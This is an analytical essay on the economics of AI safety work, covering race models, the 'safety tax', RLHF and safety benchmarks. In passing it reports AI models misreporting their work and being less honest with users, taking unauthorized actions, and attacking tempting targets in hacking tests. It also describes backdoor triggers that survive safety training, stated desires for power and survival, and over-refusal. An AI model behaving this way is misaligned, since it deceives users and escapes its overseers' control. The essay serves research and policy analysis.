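But the same tendency can make a model both more capable and less reliable. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar." According to Beaumont, the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorized behavior. Training a model to stop and ask could lower its score on a test that counts only finished tasks.

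Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model finishes 80 of 100 tasks and takes a damaging unauthorized action in five. If each such action cancels the value of ten finished tasks, the model's net value to the customer is 80 − 50 = 30. A more careful version that finishes 75 tasks and takes one such action is worth 75 − 10 = 65, more than twice as much, even though its benchmark score is five points lower. If an unauthorized action canceled the value of only one finished task, the original would be worth 75 and the more careful version 74.

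OpenAI's results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra show that a more capable model can also be more restrained. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and put tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. The older GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56 percent of tests when its usual safeguards were off. GPT-6 Astra never did, and still solved some tasks legitimately. In a set of attempts to get prohibited hacking help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol.

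It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the weeks of delay. OpenAI attributes it to several long-running projects, some of which changed pretraining, so much of it may have been under way before the pause. OpenAI also warned that monitoring, one of the added safeguards, might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. When this happens in ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task that runs through a customer's own software stops.

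The evidence is weaker still for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI never sold GPT-6.1 Astra, so there are no sales or customer complaints to compare with those for GPT-6.2 Astra. A comparison with GPT-6 Astra, the last version on sale, would mix the effect of the extra safety work with the effects of everything else OpenAI changed in between. Even OpenAI's private test results for GPT-6.1 Astra would have this problem, because GPT-6.2 Astra differs from it in more than the faults OpenAI set out to fix. Isolating the effect would require comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with a version trained the same way but without the extra safety work, and no such public comparison exists.

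## What competition already pays for

A company that cared only about sales would still have wanted to stop GPT-6.1 Astra from misreporting its work. Developers don't need a law to make them do this kind of safety work. If they already do all the safety work that is profitable, a policy can only add work that isn't, and the effect of the existing work on capability is a poor guide to the effect of the policy.

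### Where a developer stops

Suppose a developer earns w for each point of capability and pays c for each unit of safety effort x. If it values only performance, it makes w·C(x) − c·x as large as possible. Another unit is worthwhile as long as the capability it adds is worth more than the work costs, so the developer stops where

w·C′(x) = c

C′(x) is the marginal return, the slope of the capability curve. The developer stops where wC′(x) = c, which economists call a first-order condition. On the invented curve C(x) = 100 + 12x − 2x², the slope is 12 − 4x, so with w = 1 and c = 4 the developer stops at x = 2. More safety work would still make its system more capable, but not by enough to cover the cost. The developer would continue to the peak at x = 3 only if the work cost nothing.

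A developer that also values safety, at v per unit of effort, stops where

w·C′(x) + v = c

With v = 8, the developer stops adding safety work at x = 4, where capability is falling with a slope of −4. With v = 2, it stops at x = 2.5, where capability is still rising. A developer goes past the capability peak only if it values the extra safety at more than the work costs (v > c), so caring about safety doesn't always mean giving up performance.

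A rule that required two units of effort would change nothing, since all three developers already do that much. A slightly stricter rule would cost the performance-only developer little, because at the point where it stopped, the gain from a little more work about equals its cost. Its profit from safety work, 8x − 2x², falls from 8 at x = 2 to 7.5 at x = 2.5, 6 at x = 3 and 0 at x = 4. Capability keeps rising until x = 3, even though the work beyond x = 2 loses money. People who regard late safety work as a pure cost are therefore right about this developer's profit, but a modest requirement would reduce that profit only slightly and leave the developer with a more capable model.

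A developer may still stop at a point that is bad for everyone else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many harms from AI fall on third parties, such as the victims of non-consensual intimate images, so companies may invest too little in preventing them. In the formula, v includes only the harm that the developer suffers or cares about.

### Gross and net effects

The gross effect of safety work on performance is the change it causes when everything else stays the same. The net effect is the gross effect minus the performance that the same resources would have produced elsewhere. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the race model with θ, uses "safety tax" for the net effect, since money a developer spends on safety can't go to performance.

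Suppose the next thousand hours of chip time would raise a model's score by 3 points if used for safety training, or by 5 points if used for ordinary training. The gross effect of choosing safety training is +3, and the net effect is −2. A developer that cared only about performance and had a fixed number of chips would shift chip time between the two uses until an extra hour of either gave the same gain. At that point, another hour of safety training would have a positive gross effect and a net effect of zero.

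Most experiments on language models add safety training to an existing model, so they measure something close to the gross effect. An alignment bonus in such an experiment doesn't show that developers do too little safety work, because ordinary training might have raised the score more.

### Why profitable work can go undone

A developer can stop adding safety work at the right point only if it knows how the returns change as it does more. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, small models lost capability after RLHF, so a developer that tried RLHF only on small models would have stopped too early.

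Developers also choose some safety measures for reasons unrelated to how well the measures work. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* distinguishes developers that seek the most safety at a given cost from those that respond to pressure from regulators, staff or the public. Under such pressure, a developer may adopt an expensive measure that satisfies its critics and pass over a cheaper one that would do more good. It then leaves undone some safety work whose benefits to the developer would have exceeded its cost.

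Copying is another obstacle. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. If one of two equally capable developers finds a safety technique that raises its performance by 10 percent, its chance of winning rises from 50 percent to 1.1/2.1, or about 52.4 percent. If the rival copies the technique at once, both developers perform better, but the one that paid for the research is back to a 50 percent chance of winning.

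In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues warned that AI systems as a whole could become less safe if alignment becomes tied up with "commercial moats", advantages that rivals can't easily copy. They wanted companies to keep alignment data, which teaches models how to behave, separate from commercial data and share it openly. They released their own helpfulness data and planned to release the harmlessness data later. They also suggested that an independent organization with ethical and legal expertise could create a high-quality dataset for everyone.

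Sharing data spreads its benefit but weakens a company's commercial reason to produce it, which is the usual argument for public funding. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies that argument to safety research. Research produces ideas and algorithms, which spread to competitors more easily than machines do, and most of the expense comes before anyone knows whether the idea works. The paper therefore suggests that companies probably do too little exploratory safety research. It favours public grants, and adds that a law requiring AI companies to buy insurance from an insurer they jointly own would in effect make them pay for research together.

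The kinds of safety research that companies publish fit this explanation fairly well. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) categorized 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024.

| Approach | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 39% |
| Interpreting a model's internal workings | 24% |
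| Robustness to unusual inputs | 13% |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 11% |
| Systems designed to be safe from the start | 3% |
| Deliberately building small examples of misaligned models | 1% |
| Risks from interactions between AI systems | 0% |

Delaney and colleagues also asked whether each approach would help a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or make its products more useful. They expected the last three approaches in the table to progress slowly without outside funding, because companies had published little on them and had no growing incentive to do more. Human feedback, the largest category, is also the one that most clearly helps sell a product.

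The count is a rough measure of effort. Companies may keep their most valuable research secret, so the commercially useful share could be larger than the count indicates. But almost a quarter of the papers were on interpretability, which had less obvious appeal to customers. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that staff values can lead a company to do more safety research than its commercial incentives would suggest.

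### An upstream provider and its customers

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy gives the first-order condition a more detailed form. One company provides a language model, and several competing firms build it into their products. They might be travel agencies that use it to answer customers. When the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the travel agency loses business. Both the provider and the firms can pay for safety data, and accidents become rarer as the amount of data grows. Each firm adds to the provider's data until the effective total reaches

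k = (β·b·A/λ)^(1/(1 + β))

Here b measures how costly accidents are, A is how strongly the firm's profit responds to its costs, λ is the price of data, and β is how quickly data reduces accidents. With β = 1 the formula is a square root, so if accidents become four times as costly, the firm wants twice as much safety data.

The provider can charge more for a safer model, but it has to bargain over the price, so it gets only part of the benefit. Suppose it gets half and charges by subscription, and that the usefulness of its data to the firms grows with the square root of the amount. If the firms would still collect some data themselves, the provider collects only (1/2)², or a quarter, of the amount that would maximize the industry's profit. The firms make up the difference with their own data, so their products needn't be less safe, but the industry earns less than it could. A modest legal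 minimum for the provider would raise the industry's total profit, though a minimum that companies already meet would have no effect.

Companies can therefore leave profitable safety work undone even when everyone knows the curve. However, Tsoy assumes that extra safety data never makes a model less useful. The analysis also leaves out catastrophic risk, so it can't show whether companies do too little of the work that would prevent a disaster.

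*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) also models a general-purpose AI developer and a specialist that adapts its system for a particular use. Weak standards for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe. Suitable standards for both can improve safety and performance compared with no regulation, because they commit each company to doing its part. Tsoy finds no such backfiring and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. But in both models a policy can lead to safety work that also benefits the companies, so the marginal return that matters for policy isn't always the return on work beyond the profitable amount.

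### The dispute over RLHF

RLHF is the main test of these ideas, because alignment researchers developed it as a safety technique and the whole industry then adopted it. Some of these researchers want more techniques that make models both safer and more capable. They argue that even developers that don't care about safety will adopt such techniques, which makes them more valuable than safety methods that merely have no drawbacks. They accept that a developer using one may still have to choose between a little more safety and a little more performance. The added benefit comes from finding a method with a better tradeoff between the two, so it is a reason to look for new methods, but we can infer little from it about the effect of doing slightly more of an existing one.

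Others object that crediting a whole technique with an alignment bonus is misleading. The people who rate answers in RLHF can reward helpfulness, harmlessness or both. If they rewarded only helpfulness, customers would probably like the resulting model at least as much, and it wouldn't refuse their requests. On this view, competition would have led developers to adopt the part of RLHF that improves performance anyway, while further harmlessness training still makes the model less useful to customers. The evidence on over-refusal supports this, though better data can make the loss small.

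People also disagree about whether safety researchers sped up the race by developing RLHF early. Defenders say that imitating good example answers works nearly as well, that ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it was free and easy to use, and that someone would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. They also think researchers needed to solve the simple alignment problems before studying the harder ones. Critics reply that RLHF removed an obstacle to selling language models. They credit it with much of ChatGPT's success, and so with some of the investment and the rivalry between Google and Microsoft that followed. Rough guesses in early 2023 of how much ChatGPT's release had shortened the time to AGI ranged from one week to about four months.

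The two sides disagree mostly about what would have happened without the early work. If the defenders are right, developers find profitable techniques without much help, and safety researchers only brought RLHF forward a little. If the critics are right, laboratories focused on capability were slow to pursue a very profitable technique that was available to them, which would seriously undermine the idea that competition automatically pays for all the safety work that helps performance. A critic can't easily claim both that RLHF greatly accelerated AI and that developers would have adopted it just as soon anyway.

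The defenders and critics also disagree about the effect of additional research. The defenders argue that improving RLHF today has little effect on the race, since developers now have strong reasons to do it themselves. The critics argue that any safety research that removes a commercial obstacle may bring more investment and so speed up the race. They see a large gross benefit to performance as a reason for a safety researcher to work on something else.

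### How competition moves the stopping point

Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that pressure to release new models has given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools. The main example is Petri, an automated auditor that tests a model in realistic conversations designed to provoke deception, sabotage and other bad behaviour. A separate model scores the results. During 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all reduced their models' misalignment on this test while the models became more capable.

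This is good evidence that developers could improve both at once. It is weaker evidence that competition caused the improvement, because Rinehart identifies xAI, which competes in the same market, as an exception. Developers can also use audit scores to guide their alignment work, so some of the improvement may be specific to the audit. Rinehart warns that the trend may not continue as models become much more capable. An exception came within months, when GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than its predecessors but less honest with users.

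Other analysts expect competition to have the opposite effect, leading companies to put speed ahead of safety. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes one example, an economic model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that a company that delays an AI model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival.

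The first-order condition allows both effects. Suppose stronger competition raises w, the reward for each point of capability, and leaves the other numbers unchanged. The table uses the invented curve to show how much safety work two developers do.

| What the developer values | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance only | 2 | 2.5 | 2.75 |
| Performance, and safety at v = 8 | 4 | 3.5 | 3.25 |

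Both developers move towards the peak at x = 3. Competition makes the careless developer, which is below the peak, do more safety work because the work improves its product. It makes the careful one, which is above the peak, do less because the last units were lowering its performance. Rinehart could therefore be right about faults that customers notice, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about precautions that slow a company down. The example assumes that safety work uses extra money. If it uses chips that would otherwise go to capability, the careless developer stops adding safety work where the net effect reaches zero, and raising w doesn't make it do more.

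### Risk compensation

A favourable slope still doesn't guarantee that more safety work makes a disaster less likely. Robert Trager and colleagues study this problem with a safety-performance tradeoff model, which Modeling Cooperation turned into an interactive web tool. If researchers discovered how to align many AI systems with little loss of performance and told every company, the systems that companies released a few years later could still be as risky as before.

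In the model, a curve shows the highest performance a developer can reach at each level of safety. The discovery moves the curve outwards. A developer that kept its performance the same would be safer, but competition gives it a reason to build a more capable system instead and accept the old level of risk. Competition between AI companies can cancel the whole safety benefit, whereas seat belts and bicycle helmets usually still help even if people wearing them take more risks.

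A simple example with a single developer shows how the benefit can disappear. Let S be the state of safety knowledge. The developer chooses a capability C, which is also what it earns if nothing goes wrong, and the chance of avoiding disaster is 1 − C/S. A disaster leaves it with nothing, so its expected payoff is

C·(1 − C/S)

This is highest at C = S/2, where the chance of avoiding disaster is always 50 percent. Doubling safety knowledge doubles capability and leaves the risk unchanged.

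The exception is a developer that has reached what Modeling Cooperation calls a performance boundary, where further performance is prohibitively costly. Suppose the boundary is at C = 6. The table gives the chance of avoiding disaster for a careful developer and a careless one. The careful developer maximizes the payoff above, while the careless one ignores disasters and always builds the most capable system it can.

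| Safety knowledge (S) | Careful, no boundary | Careful, boundary at 6 | Careless, boundary at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 20 | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 40 | 50% | 85% | 85% |

The careless developer is already at the boundary and can't turn new safety knowledge into more capability, so every improvement makes it safer. The careful developer gets no safer until S passes 12, when it too reaches the boundary. In this model, then, small safety discoveries can help most when companies are not safety-conscious. If companies are already holding back, only a large discovery is sure to help.

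More safety knowledge can raise the risk of disaster. Suppose the developer also has something worth 2 that it loses only in a disaster, so its payoff is (C + 2)·(1 − C/S). With no boundary, when S rises from 10 to 20, the developer more than doubles its capability, and its chance of avoiding disaster falls from 60 percent to 55 percent. Modeling Cooperation considers this outcome in the competitive model highly unlikely in practice. It requires a safety improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular rule for deciding who wins.

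Safety work may also move the boundary by helping developers reach higher performance, as an alignment bonus would. Modeling Cooperation's analysis leaves out this possibility. If it does move the boundary, some risk compensation would occur even there, though probably less than among developers far from it. A positive return to capability can therefore make safety work less effective at reducing risk.

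*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of rivalry between states by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, finds that the problem is greatest for technology that competitors are holding back. If they aren't yet deploying the riskiest systems, making those systems safer encourages them to deploy, which can reduce or reverse the safety benefit. Anthropic's launch of Fable partly fits this pattern, since better safeguards led the company to sell the public a more capable model. People who value late safety work because it makes release possible count that as a gain, but an estimate of total risk must also include the added danger.

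Whether the danger outweighs the protection depends on how risk changes with capability. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that keep pace with the safety threshold turn all safety progress into capability at no risk. A developer that overestimates how far safety has advanced would pass the threshold without knowing it. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models in 2026, which suggests that they were restrained by concern about risk and not just by the limits of their technology. Better safety techniques could therefore have led them to release more capable models sooner.

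## From measurements to a model parameter

Modelers can draw on five bodies of evidence to put the effect of safety work into a race model, but these differ in almost everything that matters for estimating a slope.

| Evidence | Baseline | Safety effort and its unit | Tests | Total effect on capability | Slope or total? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning and RLHF, 2021–22 | Raw base model | Human examples and ratings (number) | Public benchmarks, people's preferences | Positive for large models, with losses on some tests | Totals, apart from one longer run of a small model |
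| Harmlessness training, 2022–26 | Helpful-only model, or the smallest dose | Safety examples (number or share) | Helpfulness scores, refusals of harmless requests | Near zero on general ability when general data is plentiful, but more over-refusal | Slopes, mostly in small models |
| Safety training of reasoning models, 2025–26 | Same model before safety training | Safety examples or training steps | Mathematics, science, programming | From a 31-point loss to a small gain, depending on the method | Mostly totals, plus one steep slope for canned refusals |
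| Claude Fable's safeguards, 2026 | Claude Mythos, or Claude Opus | Classifiers (share of tasks flagged) | Coding, computer use, science | 0 to −5 points against Mythos, +2 to +16 against Opus | Totals |
| OpenAI's pauses, 2026 | OpenAI's own schedule, or its rivals | Delay (days) | Capability indices, pretraining loss | Perhaps −1 to −2 index points | Neither: the total is an estimate from trends |

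The baseline gets much harder to beat from the top of the table to the bottom, going from a raw base model to Mythos. This change alone could explain the apparent diminishing returns, with early work helping and later work mostly hurting, even if the return on each unit of safety work stayed the same.

A thousand safety examples, a classifier that flags 8 percent of tasks and a 25-day delay can't be converted to a common unit of safety effort either. Measuring them in dollars wouldn't solve this, because a dollar can have quite a different effect depending on the method it is spent on. So the shape of a curve drawn in dollars would depend on the order in which developers happened to adopt the methods. The rows also mix networks of very different sizes, from years in which training methods changed a lot.

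The measurements belong in different parts of a race model. Most instruction tuning counts as compute for performance, Fable's classifiers affect only the product, and pauses use up time, which the model by Jensen and colleagues doesn't include. Only the second and third rows come close to measuring the effect of safety compute (X_s) on performance (p), which the model also lacks.

### Baselines and weights

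The right baseline for a marginal return is the same system with one unit less of safety work, which few sources provide. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes the awkward choice facing people who tested Fable in June. A score without the classifiers would describe a product that the public couldn't use, while a score with them would describe one that Anthropic can change at any time by retuning them. Comparing Fable with Mythos or Opus doesn't help, because neither comparison isolates the effect of making the classifiers slightly stricter.

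Capability in a race model is a single number, whereas experiments report many. Combining them requires weights:

total effect = w₁·Δ₁ + w₂·Δ₂ + … + wₙ·Δₙ

Here Δ is the change in the score on one test, w is how much that test matters relative to the others, and the weights add up to 1. The total effect can depend heavily on the weights, as in the case of InstructGPT. Compared with GPT-3, the 175B version trained with pretraining text gained 0.1 points on SQuADv2, 2.9 on HellaSwag and 15.1 on RTE, and lost 2.0 on DROP and 3.1 on French-to-English translation. With equal weights, the total effect is +2.6 points. If RTE is left out and the remaining tests are weighted equally, it is −0.5. For a customer who puts 60 percent of the weight on translation and 10 percent on each of the other four tests, including RTE, it is about −0.3.

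Weighting tasks by customer demand makes sense for a question about sales. In a race to build better AI, the weights should reflect what speeds up AI research, which probably means giving programming a lot of weight and translation hardly any. The same safety measure can therefore have a positive total effect under one set of weights and a negative one under the other, and each can be correct for its own question.

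A one-point loss can also matter more on one test than on another. Canale proposes converting each loss into the training compute needed to make up for it, much as Leike converts losses into inference compute. The conversion has to distinguish gains from losses, since alignment training sometimes improves capability.

### Safety tests that measure capability

Safety tests need as much care as capability tests. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether common safety benchmarks measure anything distinct from general ability. For each of 26 chat models, they combined scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks into one capability score, which captured about 71 percent of the variation between the models. Then they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings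 are identical, and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other.

| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people alike in decisions | 33.2% |
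| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that try to get round safety training | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5 percent on average, so the first three safety benchmarks behave like additional capability tests. Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks tracked general capability and training compute. A developer could train a bigger model and report the higher scores as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing.

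The choice of safety test can therefore decide the sign of θ in a race model. A researcher who measures safety with TruthfulQA will find that more capable models are safer, and one who uses WMDP will find that they are less safe. The WMDP result is nearly true by definition, because knowledge of biology counts as a danger on that benchmark. None of these correlations is an estimate of θ, since the developers of the most capable models may also have spent the most on safety.

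Later work has tried to separate safety from capability better. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) distinguishes honesty from accuracy by putting models under pressure to lie. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to know more facts but be less honest (compute and honesty had a correlation of −59.9 percent). *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that safety scores judge harm as well as measure skill. By that standard, GPT-5 may be less safe than GPT-2 because it can help design weapons, which GPT-2 couldn't do.

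In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran safety tests for AI agents on up to 22 models. In one test, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and judges whether each record is safe or unsafe. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower than a model would by answering "unsafe" every time. The correlation with capability, measured as general knowledge, depended on how R-Judge was scored. It was 0.71 for accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 for the share of safe records that a model recognized as safe.

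Wang and colleagues' most useful result for anyone estimating a tradeoff is that a correlation they found with seven models disappeared with 18. In the smaller set, models that were better at recognizing safe records seemed to be worse at refusing harmful tasks (a correlation of −0.64), but in the larger set the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups showed a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Many of the comparisons behind claims about an alignment tax use fewer than seven models.

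### Units, methods and selection

The choice of unit for measuring effort can also reverse a conclusion. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained language models to classify text, then attacked them by adding short strings chosen to cause mistakes. They used the successful attacks as further training examples. Larger models needed fewer examples but more compute to become robust.

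Canale reanalysed their data for spam filters of eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. The number of examples needed to bring the attacks' success rate down to 10 percent fell with model size N as N^(−0.42), while the compute needed rose as N^0.60. A model 100 times larger would need about a seventh as many examples but 16 times as much compute. Larger models therefore look easier to make safe when effort is measured in examples, but harder when it is measured in compute. Compute is the relevant measure for Jensen and colleagues' model, because their X_s is compute.

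The effect of switching to a better method can also be mistaken for the effect of doing more safety work. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a new training objective kept its advantage over a rival at every amount of training data tested. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old method loses 1 point of capability per 100 safety examples and a new one loses 0.1. A developer uses 1,000 examples with the old method and loses 10 points, then uses 5,000 with the new one and loses 5. A line through those two results slopes upward, as if 4,000 more safety examples had added 5 points, even though more examples reduce capability under either method.

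The last problem is selection, because people can study only the safety techniques that somebody chose to use or publish. Suppose ten techniques would lower a model's score by 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9 points, and developers adopt only those that lower it by 2 points or less. The adopted techniques lower the score by 1 point on average, but the average for all ten is 4.5. A law that required one of the rejected techniques would therefore lower the score more than one would predict from the adopted ones. Developers would probably adopt the method in *Alignment Pretraining* under such a rule, since it adds synthetic text to the existing training mix, needs no new algorithm and has only a marginal effect on general capability.

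Academic papers may lean the other way, toward reporting losses, because a paper that offers a remedy needs a loss to remedy. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) even defines the safety tax as a phenomenon in which safety training "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance", which excludes any study that finds a gain. Estimates can also omit failed attempts. When Howe and colleagues trained their spam filters against a weaker attack, no model of any size met Canale's target, so the compute required is unknown. Dropping such cases would understate how much compute safety requires.

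### A worked estimate

Jensen and colleagues' equation for performance can take in an effect of safety work if it gets one more factor:

p = B·X_p^β·m(X_s)

The multiplier m is 1 when safety work has no effect on performance, and 1.1 when it raises performance by 10 percent. Suppose that one unit of X_s is 1 percent of the developer's compute and that

m(X_s) = 1 + 0.06·X_s − 0.005·X_s²

These invented numbers make m rise at first and fall after X_s = 6. Suppose a researcher has data only from the early years, when developers used 2 units and performance was 10 percent higher than with none. Race models generally use constant exponents, so the researcher fits m = (1 + X_s)^γ. The early data give γ = ln 1.10 / ln 3, or about 0.087.

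| Safety compute (X_s) | True m | Average effect per unit | Marginal effect per unit | m predicted with γ = 0.087 | Marginal effect predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | +5% | +4% | 1.10 | +3.2% |
| 6 | 1.18 | +3% | 0 | 1.18 | +1.5% |
| 8 | 1.16 | +2% | −2% | 1.21 | +1.2% |

(The effects are percentages of performance without safety work.)

At 8 units, the fitted constant implies that more safety work would still improve the system, when in fact it would make it worse. The fit's predictions for m stay within about 1 percent of the truth up to X_s = 6, so ordinary benchmark noise would hide the error. Later data wouldn't correct the sign, because with a single exponent the marginal effect always has the same sign as the total effect. Fitting γ to the result at 8 units would give 0.068, which is still positive because performance there is 16 percent above its starting point.

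These are gross effects. If the extra unit of compute comes from X_p and β = 0.5, the developer also loses about half a percent of performance at either level of X_s. The net effect of that unit is then about +3.1 percent of current performance at X_s = 2 and −2.3 percent at X_s = 8, and performance peaks at about 5.4 units instead of 6. As long as safety takes a small share of a developer's compute, the shape of m matters much more than the compute diverted from X_p.

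The error can carry through to policy. With the multiplier included, a 1 percent increase in both kinds of compute changes the odds of safety by about

α − θ·(β + ε) percent

where ε is the elasticity of m, the percentage by which m changes when safety compute rises by 1 percent. Increasing both kinds of compute therefore improves safety if θ is below α/(β + ε), instead of α/β as in the original. With α = β = 0.5, the threshold is 0.87 at 2 units and 1.38 at 8 units. At 8 units the fitted constant would put it at 0.87. If θ were really 1.1, the researcher would conclude that more compute makes these developers less safe, while the true curve implies that it makes them safer. Past the peak, extra safety compute also holds performance down, which makes safety easier to achieve when θ is positive. This is a result about scaling up both inputs. What developers would do in equilibrium when the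 price changes would need a new numerical solution.

There is some theoretical reason to expect a curve. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, treats safety and capability as two directions in the space of numbers that a network uses to represent its input. Training can move the network only a limited distance, B. If the angle between the directions is φ and capability changes by ΔC, the largest possible gain in safety is

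ΔC·cos φ + sin φ·√(B² − ΔC²)

If B = 1 and the directions are at right angles, a developer that cares only about capability gains 1 unit of it and no safety. Giving up the first tenth of that gain adds 0.44 units of safety, and giving up the second tenth adds only 0.16 more. Capability is still 0.8 units above where it started, so the total effect of training on capability is positive, even though each further step towards safety lowers capability and adds less safety than the last.

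Young's theory also implies that part of the tax comes from accidental overlap between safety and unrelated skills. For a fixed set of skills, this part shrinks as networks get wider, but overlap that comes from the data itself remains. If that is right, m differs between small and large models. The theory assumes that concepts correspond to straight directions inside the network, which may be only roughly true. Its main measure of the tax squares the overlap between the two directions. Squaring discards the sign, so this measure alone can't distinguish a tax from a bonus.

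### What would measure θ

θ cannot be calculated from m, even if m is known exactly, because θ describes the reverse effect, which is how capability changes the safety that a given amount of effort produces. Suppose two models get the same safety compute and the second performs twice as well. If the odds of a safe outcome are 9 to 1 for the first and 6 to 1 for the second, then θ = ln(9/6) / ln 2, or about 0.6.

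A researcher can also fix the level of safety and ask how much effort it takes to reach it as models grow. In Jensen and colleagues' original equations, keeping s constant requires

X_s ∝ X_p^k, where k = θβ/α

Canale's measurements have this form. Canale estimates how fast the compute needed to correct a fault grows with model size, and tests whether the exponent k is above or below 1. An exponent of 1 corresponds exactly to θ = α/β, the point at which the effect of compute prices on safety changes sign in Jensen and colleagues' model. Measuring k can therefore determine the sign of that effect without measuring θ, α and β separately.

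Besides the spam filters, Canale corrected four kinds of fault in Qwen2.5 models. The ranges below are wide partly because they account for several faults being tested at once.

| Fault to correct | Largest model | Exponent k | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on a spam filter | 2.6B | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 |
| False answers | 72B | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 |
| Stated desires for power, wealth or survival | 72B | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 |
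| Agreeing with the user's opinions | 72B | 0.83 | 0.52 to 1.15 |
| Planted bad behaviour, trigger known | 14B | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 |
| Planted bad behaviour, trigger unknown | 14B | No estimate | – |

For the first three faults, k is below 1, so safety compute can grow more slowly than training compute and still be enough. In the race model, this favours cheap compute. It doesn't mean that capability makes safety easier, since k and θ are positive for two of the three. In the last row, the researcher planted a trigger that made the model produce a hostile phrase, then ran safety training without the trigger. This removed the behaviour at only one of five model sizes. For a fault that developers don't know about, the compute required may have no useful upper limit.

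The result for false answers is less encouraging than the low exponent suggests, because larger untrained models already gave fewer false answers (12 percent at 72B against 53 percent at 0.5B) and so needed a smaller reduction to reach the 10 percent target. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's own starting rate, the exponent rose to 0.57, from 0.09 measured in a comparable way. Canale also counted only the compute for training, which leaves out the work of finding the faults and checking the results. In models of 3B and above, checking took between 45 and 71 percent of the chip time.

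A more serious problem is that k seems to rise with model size. For stated desires, the estimated exponent near the 72B model was 0.99, about twice the figure for the whole range. Canale proves that k must rise when the total effort is a sum over several risks that grow at different rates. Suppose the compute needed for safety is N^0.5 + 0.01·N^1.5, with N measured in multiples of the smallest model. The exponent is 0.54 between N = 1 and N = 10, 0.76 between 10 and 100, and 1.24 between 100 and 1,000. A developer whose largest model was at N = 100 would have good reason to think that the compute needed for safety was growing more slowly than model size, and would discover only with the next generation that it had started growing faster.

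*Safety tax functions*, an essay on dangerous technologies in general, gives a reason why the exponent might later fall again. Some safety problems have a solution that people can keep reusing with little effort, such as error-correcting codes for noisy signals. Others, such as computer security, need continuing work as the technology advances. The essay predicts that the required ratio of safety work to capability work will climb to a peak and then settle at a lower level. In that case k would be above 1 before the peak and below 1 after it, and no constant θ could describe both periods. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike similarly distinguishes alignment work that every new generation of AI needs from a one-time search for a method that works indefinitely.

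Other studies from 2025 and 2026 come closer to holding safety effort fixed, by comparing models of different sizes from one family. They disagree about the sign:

- *aiXamine* (2026) found that safety improved with size up to about 4 billion parameters and then levelled off, in families that shared the same post-training. θ would be negative for small models and near zero for larger ones.
- *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) put agents under pressure to hit performance targets. In 12.5 percent of cases, OpenAI's 20B open model behaved safely and its 120B version did not. With Alibaba's Qwen3.6, the larger model was safe in 16.2 percent of cases where the smaller one failed, and the reverse happened in only 1.2 percent.
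- *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's lives, found that moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 added 0.71 to the capability score and lowered the safety score by 0.09.
- *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) trained 13 models on insecure computer code and looked for bad behaviour in other areas. Larger models tended to become more misaligned (a correlation of 0.67), mainly because of those above 200 billion parameters.

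Howe and colleagues' results for models not trained against attacks are similarly mixed. Their attack fooled the smallest model almost every time on film reviews and the largest less than 20 percent of the time. On spam, one model was easier to fool than another, despite being more than 50 times larger.

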